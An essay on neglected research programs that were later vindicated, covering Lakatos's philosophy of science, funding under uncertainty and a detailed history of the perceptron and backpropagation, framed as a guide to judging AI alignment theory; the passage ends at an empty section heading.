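# Neglected research programs that were later vindicated, and what they imply for judging alignment theory

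## What does it mean for a research program to be neglected and later vindicated?

A research program is neglected when it gets few people, little money or few outlets for its results compared with its rivals. Some neglected programs later became central to their fields. Neural networks, computer systems built from simple connected units that learn by adjusting their connections, spent long periods out of favor before they became the basis of modern AI. Medicines made from messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the cell's protein-making machinery, were regarded as a fringe pursuit before the COVID-19 vaccines. Others have stayed marginal. Few physicists work on cold fusion, the claimed release of nuclear energy at room temperature, and few psychologists on parapsychology, the study of telepathy and similar claimed powers.

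Both groups interest philosophers of science and research funders, because someone has to decide which unusual work to support before anyone knows how it will turn out.

### What a research program is

The term "research program" comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), who used it for a sequence of theories that share a "hard core" of central claims. Scientists in the program keep the core and revise the hypotheses around it, which Lakatos called the "protective belt."

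The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) illustrates this with Newtonian astronomy. The core is Newton's three laws of motion plus the law of gravitation, which alone cannot predict what will appear in the night sky. To get a prediction, the astronomer has to add assumptions about the positions, masses and speeds of the heavenly bodies. If a planet strays from its predicted path, the astronomer keeps the law of gravitation, blames the added assumptions, and looks for another body whose pull could explain the deviation.

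Sometimes no undiscovered body explains an anomalous orbit. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's laws could not account for, but they kept his theory until Einstein's replaced it. Lakatos thought they were right to wait, even though Newton turned out to be wrong. But he did not want to excuse every kind of stubbornness, so he called a program progressive if its successive versions make new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they do not.

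### Disbelieved, unfunded, ignored, refuted

Stories about neglected science tend to conflate four problems, each of which can occur without the others. Peers may disbelieve an idea, funders may decline to pay for it, nobody may notice it, or the evidence may count against it.

A research program can be widely doubted without being neglected, as long as plenty of people still work on it. Through most of the nineteenth century, many chemists built their research on John Dalton's atomic theory without believing in it. One of them, Frankland, did not want to be a "blind believer" in atoms but planned to go on using the theory "as a useful ladder", as Whitt recounts in *Theory Pursuit* (1990).

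The astronomer Otto Struve's 1952 proposal to search for Jupiter-like planets close to Sun-like stars lacked resources. The astrophysicist Avi Loeb writes in Scientific American's *The Empty Half of the Glass May Also Be Full* that mainstream astronomers took four decades to agree that such a risky search was worth the telescope time. Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz found such a planet in 1995 and later shared a Nobel Prize for it. In Gregor Mendel's case, biologists ignored the rules of heredity he published in 1866, rather than evaluating and rejecting them, until two others rediscovered the rules three decades later.

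Copernican astronomy survived refutation, which sounds like the most final of the four. If the Earth travels around the Sun, the nearest stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over the year. The shift was too small for the instruments of the time, and astronomers didn't measure it until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published in 1543 and long after they had accepted that the Earth moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Copernican astronomy as "born 'refuted'" for this reason. A failed prediction counts against the core and the added assumptions together, and here the error was in an assumption about how large the shift would look from Earth.

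Neglect, as defined at the start, refers only to a lack of people, money and outlets. It doesn't include disbelief, which is often a reasonable response to a true idea. Physics World's *Throwing the book at bad ideas* gives the example of quantization, the idea that energy comes in discrete packets. Physicists had no widely accepted evidence that it was a fundamental property until Einstein's work on the specific heat of solids in 1907. The article also partly defends the cardinals who allegedly refused to look through Galileo's telescope, because the device was new, hard to use and, for all they knew, a source of illusions.

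### Grades of vindication

A research program is vindicated when a field later accepts its central claim or comes to depend on its method. Vindication comes in degrees, and the degree is rarely clear from the popular stories.

In the clearest cases, the program's central claim was true. Mendel's rules describe how traits pass from parents to offspring, and there are giant planets close to Sun-like stars. In other cases the method worked, whether or not the ideas behind it were true. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer separate work on a theory from work on a technology in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, and the two succeed by different standards. A neural network that recognizes speech vindicates the method of building such networks, even if brains work quite differently.

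In the weakest grade of vindication, only a descendant of the idea succeeds. Dalton thought atoms were indivisible, and the atom survived only within a theory he would not have recognized, in which atoms can be split. Alfred Wegener's continental drift, proposed in 1912, falls between the weakest and strongest grades. Wegener was right that continents move, but most geologists accepted this only once plate tectonics supplied a mechanism.

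The number of successes depends a good deal on which grade of vindication we count. If a descendant's success counts, almost any old idea qualifies, because someone can usually find a modern theory that resembles it. This weakest grade is also the least useful to a funder, because resemblance doesn't show whether money spent on the original program would have brought the later success sooner.

### Pursuing an idea and accepting it

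In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it "as if it were true", from pursuing it, which means working on it. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) borrows a fuller description of pursuit from the philosopher Peter Achinstein: pursuing a hypothesis includes stating it precisely, relating it to other hypotheses, applying it to new areas, drawing out its consequences and testing them. It does not include believing the hypothesis or even thinking it probable.

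Laudan's distinction answers what philosophers call the problem of innovation, which *Scientific Promise* (Fischer 2026) sets out. A new theory is nearly always less tested and less developed than the established theory it competes with. If scientists should rely only on the best-supported theory, nobody could rationally work on a new one, and science would stop. Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher and friend of Lakatos, made a related complaint about critics who demand, before the work begins, a guarantee of results that only the work can supply.

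Fischer reports an argument by Eli Lichtenstein that Copernicus had a forecast rather than a finished system to rival Ptolemy's old Earth-centered astronomy. Copernicus judged that further tinkering was unlikely to make the Ptolemaic systems both simpler and more accurate, and that he might do better by starting from a different place. An astronomer of the time could agree that Ptolemy's system was better developed and still think Copernicus was spending his time well.

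Scientists need different criteria for pursuing a theory than for accepting it. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) points out that if they only relaxed their criteria for acceptance, the best-established theory would still come out on top every time, and everyone would work on that. Loose analogies and rules of thumb can support pursuing a theory even when they wouldn't support accepting it. But the standard for pursuit can also be harder to meet, because the idea has to promise enough to justify the effort. In the 1880s the chemist van 't Hoff judged the kinetic-molecular theory, which correctly explains heat and gas pressure by the motion of molecules, as if it were an investment. Whitt writes that van 't Hoff thought it not worth pursuing because, by his reckoning, it barely earned the going interest rate of 4%.

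Laudan measured a research tradition's promise by its rate of progress, meaning how fast its theories were improving at solving problems. He thought it rational to pursue the tradition with the highest rate, a rule that von Eckardt (1990) states and then criticizes in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*. Judging by rate gives a young program a chance against an old one with a long list of achievements. It helps a neglected program less, because three people will solve few problems in a year however good their idea is.

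### Why a funder can stop at pursuit

A funder can decide whether to pay for more work on a theory without deciding whether the theory is true. Duerr and Fischer treat the funding decision as weighing costs against benefits, where the expected gain depends on how valuable the possible results are and how likely the project is to reach them. Suppose a funder gives a program a one in ten chance of success and thinks success would be worth $100 million. The expected gain is $10 million, so a $1 million grant is worth making even if the funder believes the program is probably wrong.

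The funder does still need some estimate of the odds. At one chance in a million, the same program has an expected gain of $100 and the grant is a waste. With neglected programs the odds are usually the very thing in dispute, so the distinction between pursuit and acceptance makes the funder's question easier without making it easy. (Some projects avoid the difficulty because they pay off either way. Physicists expected to learn a great deal from the search for the Higgs boson, a particle that their standard theory predicted, whether they found it or ruled it out.)

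Money is also limited. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce complained that proposals for hypotheses "inundate us in an overwhelming flood", while testing each one is slow and expensive. A funder therefore has to compare programs, and the best set of programs need not include the best single one. Šešelja and colleagues imagine a research center choosing among four theories, of which two look equally promising, a third is slightly behind, and the fourth is poor. If one of the top two would use up the whole budget, the center may do better to fund the other one and the third. *String Theory and General Methodology; a Reciprocal Evaluation* (2009) compares research funders to venture capital investors for similar reasons and recommends that they not put all their money on one idea. The same paper calls joining a new program early a high-risk strategy. The risk may be too high for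 a young scientist who needs a job, even if the field would benefit from someone taking it.

All of these judgments concern a program's prospects, whereas vindication is judged in hindsight. Fischer distinguishes the two and warns that people who assess past research may hold it to present-day standards. Whether a program succeeded doesn't settle whether it was a good bet on the evidence of its time.

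### The four cells

Research programs fall into four groups, depending on whether they had funding and whether they turned out to be right. A program counts as right here if it achieved any grade of vindication.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Funded** | The search for the Higgs boson. Textbooks tell these cases as ordinary progress. | Trofim Lysenko's biology in the Soviet Union. A few become scandals; most fade from view. |
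| **Unfunded** | Struve's planet search. The popular stories come from here, but right ideas that nobody ever recognized belong here too and leave almost no record. | Proposals that would have failed. Apart from a few famous controversies, they leave almost no record. |

Official backing does not prove that a research program has merit. Lysenko rejected Mendelian genetics, yet he rose to dominate Soviet biology with Stalin's support and persecuted the geneticists who disagreed.

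Nearly all the popular stories are about people who were right but whose colleagues rejected them. *Science advances one funeral at a time*, a post addressed to alignment researchers, lists eight of them, including Ignaz Semmelweis, who told doctors to wash their hands; Barry Marshall, who drank a culture of bacteria to show that they cause ulcers; and Katalin Karikó, who worked on mRNA. The post mentions lost funding only in Karikó's case. The other seven stories are about ridicule, hostile colleagues or rejection by journals, which is a looser idea of neglect than a funder needs.

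These eight cases don't show that ridicule is a sign of genius. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but "they also laughed at Bozo the clown", a line that Today in Science History's *Bozo Quotes* traces to his book *Broca's Brain*. *They laughed at Galileo* (2008), a post on a University of Richmond blog, argues that the ridiculed genius almost never turns up in modern science. It offers Wegener as about the only candidate and says physicists took Einstein seriously more or less at once. That seems too strong, given Marshall and Karikó. A commenter on the list of eight made a more modest point that is harder to reject, which is that most of the exciting claims they had seen experts dismiss, such as a neutrino that traveled faster than light, were false.

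Survivorship bias is the error of drawing lessons only from cases that succeeded, which people remember because they succeeded. It makes the survivors' habits, such as stubbornness in the face of criticism, look like causes of success, when the people who failed may have been just as stubborn. It also hides how often neglected work is right. Loeb argues that for every rejected idea that barely made it, there must have been many good ones that never did, just as one ant in the kitchen means more out of sight. He is probably right that some good ideas are missing from the record, but so are the failures. Nobody has counted either group, so we can't tell from the stories alone whether neglected work is right more or less often than people think.

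### Alignment theory and the questions it raises

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Alignment theory is its mathematical and conceptual branch, which is small and has little funding. Alignment theorists appeal to the history of neglected programs partly because most academics until recently dismissed alignment as "very fringe", as the AI professor David Krueger put it in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Another reason is that conceptual work is often hard to evaluate when it is new, as Richard Ngo argues in *What just happened*.

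Whether the history helps their case depends on several questions. Why did neural networks lose their support, and how did they regain it? Did funders really withhold money from mRNA research? Why did scientists come to accept other ideas they had rejected, but not cold fusion or parapsychology? How often did a program stall only because it needed a tool that did not exist yet? Could anyone at the time have told the promising programs from the hopeless ones, by Lakatos's test or another? Do grant reviewers turn down unusual work too often, how often is such work right, and how much should funders spend on it? Which past cases, if any, does alignment theory resemble?

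## Why did neural networks lose their support in the 1960s?

In the early 1960s three American groups were building learning machines out of artificial neurons, mostly with military money. By 1970 two of them had moved to other work and the third was short of funds. Most of the researchers had left before the publication of *Perceptrons* (1969), the book usually blamed for the decline. In it, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) correctly proved that the simplest of these machines could not perform certain tasks, but their proofs cover less than people often suppose.

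### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, developed the perceptron in the late 1950s as a simplified model of how a brain might learn to recognize things. Its basic part is a unit with several inputs, each of which is on (1) or off (0). Every input has a weight, a number that sets how much the input counts for or against. The unit adds up the weights of the inputs that are on and compares the sum with a threshold. In symbols, with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and threshold θ, the unit outputs 1 if

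w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ

and outputs 0 otherwise.

The unit can learn its weights from examples, so nobody has to program them. A trainer shows it a pattern and compares its output with the right answer. If the output is right, the weights stay the same. If the unit outputs 0 when it should output 1, the weight of every input that was on goes up by a small fixed amount. If it outputs 1 when it should output 0, those weights go down by the same amount. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and only the first input is on, with a weight of 0.2, so the unit outputs 0. If the right answer is 1 and each correction adds 0.1, three corrections raise the weight to 0.5, and the unit then outputs 1.

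A correction for one pattern can spoil the answer to another, so it isn't obvious that the process ever ends. Rosenblatt showed in 1960 that it does, but his guarantee holds only if some setting of the weights gets every pattern right. Minsky, his high school classmate, did not believe the result at first and later expressed "tremendous admiration" for Rosenblatt for guessing it.

Mikel Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) describes the first full machine, the Mark I, which had a "retina" of 400 light sensors, 512 intermediate "association units" and eight output units. The wires from the sensors to the association units were fixed and largely random, so only the connections from the association units to the output units could learn. The machine filled a room, and each adjustable weight was a dial with its own electric motor.

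The Office of Naval Research (ONR), the US Navy agency that funded the perceptron, announced it to the press in July 1958, before the machine had been built. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* quotes the resulting New York Times headline, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself." The demonstration was a simulation on an IBM computer, which learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right of its field and was correct 97 times out of 100. Rosenblatt told the newspaper that later perceptrons would recognize people and translate speech from one language to another.

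The perceptron was unusually well suited to telling left from right because it grouped images by how much they overlapped on its retina, regardless of shape. For the same reason, it could not have told squares from triangles that appeared in random places. Rosenblatt said so in his scientific papers, but the newspapers did not report it.

Two other groups soon joined in. At Stanford University, Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff built a similar unit, the adaline, with a learning rule that makes larger corrections for larger errors. At the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI), Charles Rosen's group started work after a visit from Rosenblatt, who was looking for engineers to make a weight that was smaller and cheaper than a motorized dial.

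### Exclusive-or

The simplest function that a single unit cannot compute is exclusive-or, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on and 0 otherwise. Each of the four possible input pairs puts a condition on the unit's weights.

| x₁ | x₂ | Right answer | Condition on the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

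Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. The top row makes θ positive, so w₁ + w₂ must be larger than θ, but the bottom row requires it to be smaller. No weights can meet all four conditions, so training cannot find them. Geometrically, the four cases are the corners of a square, and a single unit divides the square with a straight line. No straight line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other.

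Adding one unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This "hidden" unit has a weight of 1 from each input and a threshold of 1.5, so it comes on only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5, a weight of 1 from each input, and a weight of −2 from the hidden unit. When one input is on, the output unit's sum is 1, which passes the threshold. When both inputs are on (1 + 1 − 2) or neither is, the sum is 0, so the output unit stays off.

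Liu (2024) points out in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks* that the field knew about this flaw before Minsky and Papert wrote about it, contrary to the popular story that they revealed it to a surprised field. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proved in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute any function of true-or-false inputs, and Minsky's own 1954 doctoral thesis contained many such networks. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of a single layer and named extra layers as the most attractive remedy, but Hawkins wrote that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate layers.

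### What *Perceptrons* proved

Minsky and Papert studied a machine much like Rosenblatt's, with one layer of adjustable weights fed by association units, but they allowed each association unit to receive input from only a small part of the retina. Without this restriction there would have been little to prove, because a single association unit connected to every point could do the whole task by itself. The restriction was also realistic, since an association unit in the Mark I had at most 40 connections to the 400 sensors.

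One theorem concerns parity, the task of telling whether the number of points switched on is odd or even. (With two points, this is exclusive-or.) Minsky and Papert proved that computing parity requires at least one association unit to receive input from every point on the retina, however large the retina is.

Another result concerns connectedness, whether a figure is in one piece. Here too, at least one association unit must cover a number of points that grows without limit as the retina grows. The proof is easiest to follow when each association unit covers only a small patch. It uses figures made of three long horizontal bars, one above another. At the left end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar, and another link does the same at the right end. If both links go up, the bottom bar is separate, and if both go down, the top bar is separate. If one goes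 up and the other down, the figure is in one piece.

If the bars are so long that no association unit covers both ends, the machine cannot classify every arrangement of the links correctly. With both links up, the figure is disconnected, so the output unit's sum must be below its threshold. Flipping the left link down connects the figure, so the flip must increase the sum. The figure is also connected when the left link is up and the right link is down, so the sum must be above the threshold there too. Flipping the left link down from that position changes the association units near that end exactly as before and leaves the rest unchanged, so the sum increases again and stays above the threshold. But the top bar is now loose, and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as connected. This is the exclusive-or problem again, with links in place of inputs, because the figure is connected only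 when exactly one link is down.

Minsky and Papert added that an ordinary computer can do both tasks with a short program and very little memory. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people can't do them at a glance either. Nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. This is a fair answer if the aim is to model human perception, as Rosenblatt's was, but a poor one for anyone trying to build a useful machine.

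Block's better point was that nobody in the field regarded the single-layer machine as the goal. He wrote that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for "the final structure". Their book has only a short passage on machines with several adjustable layers, and no comparable theorem about them. Minsky and Papert wrote that they saw no reason to think the perceptron's virtues would carry over to these machines. They presented this as an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. The judgment turned out to be wrong.

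### Did the book kill the field?

Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* notes that Minsky often gets the credit for ending perceptron research, and adds other causes such as hype and cuts in government funding. Minsky accepted the credit, telling the New Yorker in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons up to 1969, "but our book put a stop to those".

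Researchers who had stopped working on neural networks gave Olazaran a different account when he interviewed them two decades later. Widrow gave them up in about 1965 or 1966 because his group could not train more than one layer. They "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", he said. Meanwhile, the same learning rule was doing very well in antennas that tuned out interference, and it was later used in telephone modems. When *Perceptrons* appeared, Widrow thought its theorems were good mathematics but largely irrelevant, because his group had already been working on more complicated networks.

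At SRI, the Army funded a machine called Minos, which had 6,600 adjustable weights. In an early test, its operators trained it on 75 slides of military map symbols. After 75 rounds, it still got about five of these training slides wrong per round, and the test ended when the projector broke down. The Army contract ran out in January 1966. Rosen recalled that "it was getting harder to do a little more each time", and that it no longer seemed worth the effort. The group turned to symbolic AI, the rival approach that builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules. It hired one of Minsky's former students to teach it the programming language LISP and began work on a mobile robot called Shakey.

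So two of the three groups had left about three years before the book was published, and it can't have driven them out. Minsky himself may still have contributed. He had been making many of the same arguments since the late 1950s, in print and in public quarrels with Rosenblatt that people remembered as entertainment. He also advised the SRI group a couple of times, and Rosen said he "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Olazaran concludes that the arguments did damage well before 1969, which is plausible for the field's reputation. Nils Nilsson, who joined the SRI group in 1961, recalled in a passage Liu quotes that a researcher there had warned him the subject was "premature" and could hurt his career. But neither Widrow nor the SRI researchers gave Minsky's criticism as their main reason for leaving. They were speaking long afterwards and had reputations to protect, but they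 had little to gain by admitting that they had failed to solve a problem.

The book seems to have mattered more to people who might otherwise have entered the field. Minsky thought he and Papert had proved too much and left no easy results for students. The field also lost three of its early researchers. McCulloch and Pitts died in 1969, and Rosenblatt drowned in a sailing accident in 1971, at the age of 43.

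### Why nobody could train several layers

The perceptron's learning rule requires the correct response for each unit. The trainer supplies it for the output unit, but a hidden unit has no correct response of its own, because the response that would help the output unit depends on all the other weights. When the machine makes a mistake, it is therefore unclear which unit caused it.

Widrow's group solved a special case of training two layers. Its larger machine, the madaline, put several adalines side by side and took a majority vote of their outputs. If the vote was wrong, the machine corrected the adaline whose output was closest to switching. This worked because the vote followed a fixed, known rule. The group had no general way to correct the first layer if the second could also learn. In 1962 Widrow described a procedure for two layers and reported some success with a network of four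 units, but he could offer no guarantee like the one for a single layer, and the procedure led to nothing better.

SRI didn't solve the problem either. Nilsson remembered Rosen in his office with pads of squared paper, working through one scheme after another by hand. Rosenblatt included the problem in a list of fifteen unsolved ones in his 1962 book. The list also included telling a figure from its background, which he counted among the "most baffling impediments" to further progress. Part of the difficulty was that the units had an abrupt threshold, so a small change to a weight usually left the output exactly the same and didn't show which direction would help. Backpropagation, which eventually trained several layers together using smoother units, reached a wide audience only in 1986. Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* recounts that its best-known paper appeared in Nature that year.

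Liu thinks exclusive-or became a damaging example because it exposed this gap. A two-layer network that solves it was easy to draw, but if a person chose the hidden unit's weights, the machine had not learned them. If the hidden units were random, as in the Mark I, harder tasks would need far too many of them. The learning rules that people had improvised had to be readjusted for every problem. Critics could therefore accept that multilayer networks were powerful and still object that there was no reliable way to find their weights.

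### The money

Rosenblatt kept working on neural networks after the others stopped. In his last years he was working on Tobermory, a room-sized perceptron that he hoped would see, hear and speak, but he never found the money to build it on the scale he wanted.

It is uncertain how much funding Rosenblatt had. Marvin Denicoff, an ONR official for about three decades, told Olazaran that in the 1960s ONR had funds "at the level of $40 or 50 K", while the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could give hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. Rosenblatt asked ARPA and the National Science Foundation for larger sums but did not get them. Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell University, remembered larger sums. At a memorial in July 1971, he said that only a few years earlier Rosenblatt had "hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in research grants",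 which then "melted like summer snow".

The two accounts may be compatible. The larger figure may cover much more than perceptrons, since O'Brien spoke of "agencies" in the plural, and by then Rosenblatt was also running experiments on memory in rats and searching for planets around other stars. Both figures come from people's recollections, and Olazaran found little information about the later grants.

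O'Brien blamed the Mansfield Amendment, a clause in the Pentagon's budget for 1970 that limited its research funding to work directly relevant to a military need. The amendment may well have hurt Rosenblatt in his last two years, since his work was hard to justify as military research. But it cannot explain what happened to Widrow's group or SRI, which had left the field by 1966, or why Rosenblatt had already failed to raise more money. Denicoff said he knew "for a fact" that this failure came well before Minsky and Papert's book. Growth in American science funding had slowed from about 1965, and agencies were asking harder questions about practical benefits.

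The leading symbolic AI laboratories had an easier time getting funding. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* describes how ARPA supported well-connected groups without formal competition or any commitment to specific results, and most of its AI money went to MIT and Stanford. The first head of ARPA's computing office had taught at MIT and later returned there to run a project that ARPA funded. Rosenblatt was an outsider by comparison. He also could not get a security clearance because he had taken part in a peace movement during the Korean War, though ONR found ways to work with him.

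### Why the officials said no

Marshall Yovits, who was responsible for Rosenblatt's ONR grants until the early 1960s, said the agency rarely paid for big projects. He also thought a large perceptron "would have been pointless". Rosenblatt had shown that his device worked in a simple way, and researchers were losing interest because they saw no future in it.

Denicoff's reasons were more general. Rosenblatt was not promising the large practical benefit that ARPA would have wanted. Denicoff also had a theory that any funding program makes 80 or 90 percent of its progress in the first few years, because the bright ideas come out quickly and progress is much harder after that. Budgets seldom grow, so each exciting new field displaces an older one, and the people in the older one complain. He said he had lost count of how often he had heard "if I had had one more year".

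It is easy to sympathize with Denicoff, since an official who granted every request for one more year would never have money for anything new. But researchers make that request whether or not they are about to succeed, so it isn't evidence for or against their work. Denicoff's theory of early progress fits this case badly, because nearly all of what neural networks achieved came decades later. He was more careful about the effect of funding, and warned that it was "too easy an answer" to assume that Rosenblatt would have got further with more money.

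### A reasonable refusal or a social victory?

Rosenblatt wanted to build a bigger machine with the old learning rule, but it would still have had no good way to train its hidden layers. The people who knew most about this problem, and had good reason to hope it could be solved, had chosen to spend their careers on something else. An official in 1966 could reasonably refuse a large grant as a poor bet that year without having an opinion on whether neural networks would ever work.

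Olazaran argues in Social Studies of Science that the official reading of the debate, in which neural networks had to be abandoned, came from the rise of symbolic AI and its need for legitimacy. His thesis gives evidence for this. Minsky said he and Papert began their study when neural network researchers were trying to get money for bigger machines, and Papert admitted in 1988 that there had been "some hostility" behind it. Papert also said that AI had come to "appropriate our work as a proof that neural nets were universally bad". In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, counted the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their own view, but there were few competitors partly because hardly anyone was being paid to develop one.

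Olazaran claims more than his evidence supports, because he adopts the principle, from the sociologists Harry Collins and Bruno Latour, that evidence alone never settles a scientific dispute. If so, every settled dispute would have been won for social reasons rather than by better arguments, including the ones that scientists settled correctly, and the principle couldn't help us distinguish neural networks from cold fusion. His narrower claim doesn't depend on that principle. Minsky and Papert had theorems about single-layer networks and only a hunch about networks with more layers, but much of the field treated both as proven.

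Refusing a large machine was therefore sound, but nearly abandoning the training problem is harder to defend. All three groups had run into it, Minsky and Papert had called it important, and mathematicians could have worked on it for far less than the price of a room full of hardware. One defense is that able people had already spent several years on the problem and got almost nowhere. Membership of the main American computing society's AI group roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by mid-1978, so a general lack of interest in AI was not the reason.

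## How did neural networks survive and win?

A few researchers kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, mostly in psychology and neuroscience rather than AI. In 1986 some of them showed that a method called backpropagation could train networks with several layers, which Rosenblatt's generation had been unable to do. The field grew quickly, lost favor again in the mid-1990s, and became the main approach to AI after a network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012.

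### The 1970s

The Americans who kept working on neural networks included Stephen Grossberg, James Anderson and Leon Cooper. Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari worked in Japan. Teuvo Kohonen, Christoph von der Malsburg, David Willshaw and Geoffrey Hinton worked in Europe, where Olazaran thinks the field held up better. They mostly studied memory and the wiring of the brain. The psychologist David Rumelhart later described them as "pretty much in isolation" from one another. Hinton started a doctorate at Edinburgh in 1972, and his adviser told him every week that he was wasting his time, according to *Mr. Robot* (Onstad, 2018).

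These researchers had little standing in AI, but some of them had money. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research, which had once funded Rosenblatt, gave Rumelhart, Hinton and James McClelland grants to model human thought. McClelland told Stanford HAI that he "was never thinking about building an AI". Because the program was based in psychology, it didn't have to compete with symbolic AI for the same grants.

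Paul Werbos had no such support. As a doctoral student in applied mathematics at Harvard, he worked out a form of backpropagation and took it to Minsky in 1970 or 1971. He told Olazaran that he had presented it as a way around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and that Minsky called it unpromising. Werbos was disappointed, so his account deserves some caution, but Minsky also remembered the idea. Minsky said it was "certainly trivial", that computers at the time were perhaps too slow for it, and that such methods usually got stuck.

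Werbos's thesis committee didn't think the neural network version was enough for a doctorate. A political scientist, Karl Deutsch, suggested applying the method to political data, so its first use was forecasting nationalism. In the early 1980s, Werbos proposed the neural network version again to Charles Smith, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who turned him down. By Werbos's account, Smith then moved to a foundation and helped finance Rumelhart's group. Rumelhart said he had never heard of Werbos until well after publishing his own version.

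### How backpropagation works

Hinton and Anderson brought the scattered researchers together at a small meeting in La Jolla, California, in 1979. Rumelhart, McClelland and others formed a group at the nearby university in 1981, and in 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published the version of backpropagation that caught on. David Parker and Yann LeCun had each arrived at something similar a year earlier. Rosenblatt had described a "back-propagating error correction procedure" in 1962, but he had no workable theory of it.

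The method replaces the perceptron's abrupt threshold with an output that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the unit's weighted sum increases. A small change to any weight therefore changes the network's final output slightly, and it becomes possible to calculate whether increasing that weight would make the error larger or smaller. Training repeats four steps:

1. Show the network a pattern and let the signals pass forward to the output units.
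2. Compare each output with the right answer, which gives each output unit an error.
3. Pass these errors backward through the same connections, so that each hidden unit gets an error of its own.
4. Adjust every weight in proportion to the signal that came through it and the error of the unit it leads to.

The third step is the new one. If oⱼ is the output of hidden unit j, wₖⱼ is the weight of its connection to a later unit k, and δₖ is that later unit's error, then the hidden unit's error is

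δⱼ = oⱼ(1 − oⱼ) × Σₖ wₖⱼδₖ

The sum assigns the hidden unit a share of each later unit's error, based on how strongly it influenced that unit. The factor in front is largest when the hidden unit's output is 0.5 and close to zero when the output is near 0 or 1, so units with outputs near 0.5 change the most.

Suppose a hidden unit with an output of 0.5 feeds two output units through weights of 2 and −1. Their errors are 0.1 and 0.05, so both outputs were too low. The weighted sum of these errors is 0.2 − 0.05, or 0.15, and multiplying it by 0.25 gives the hidden unit an error of about 0.04. This positive error means the hidden unit should have been more active, so the weights on its active inputs increase.

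This removed the obstacle that had stopped Widrow and the Stanford Research Institute group, because hidden units no longer needed correct responses supplied from outside. The backward pass also takes no more computing than the forward one. But the method had no guarantee like Rosenblatt's. If we picture the network's error as height in a landscape where each place is a setting of the weights, backpropagation always moves downhill, so it may stop in a hollow that is not the lowest point. Rumelhart and his colleagues admitted this, but reported that it hardly ever mattered in their simulations.

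### The revival and the dispute over scaling

One early demonstration was NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg gave it 80 hidden units and trained it on 1,024 words until it got 95 percent of the sounds right. On new text from the same speaker, it got 78 percent right. A commercial system built from hand-written rules still did better, but it had taken years to develop, compared with a summer for NETtalk.

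By one count that Olazaran cites, the field grew from 200 researchers to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. At a conference in Utah in 1986, a speaker mentioned something Widrow had done in 1963, and Widrow had to raise his hand and introduce himself because nobody there knew what he looked like.

Minsky and Papert were not persuaded. They reissued their book in 1988 with a new chapter, and Papert made their case to a general audience in *One AI or Many?* (1988). One of the new networks had needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn exclusive-or, a simple function that a single unit cannot compute. Another had needed 45,200 to learn parity, which is whether the number of active inputs is odd or even, with only four inputs. Papert saw no theory showing that results on "toy-sized problems" would hold up on realistic ones, and he warned that networks "scale very badly".

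Minsky and Papert wrote in *Perceptrons* (1969) that such machines do well on very simple problems but "deteriorate very rapidly" on harder ones, and that making them bigger seldom helps much. In 1988 they said the same of any method that improves by small steps, which they thought nearly always became impractical on large problems.

Supporters of neural networks had no good evidence either. The Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, was about to spend $33 million on neural networks over 28 months, after a study proposed $390 million over eight years. Its deputy director of research, Fields, called the program a gamble on the belief that large networks would do well on large problems even though small ones did poorly on small problems. He admitted that the theory was "not good enough" to support that belief.

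Fields's belief turned out to be right and Minsky and Papert's forecast wrong. Given enough data and computing power, networks kept improving as they grew. Minsky and Papert were correct that nobody had shown this in 1988, and it was fair to demand evidence. But they were wrong to expect failure because success was unproven, much as they had with multilayer machines in 1969. The mistake took more than twenty years to become obvious, and for most of that time their forecast looked pretty good.

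### The second decline

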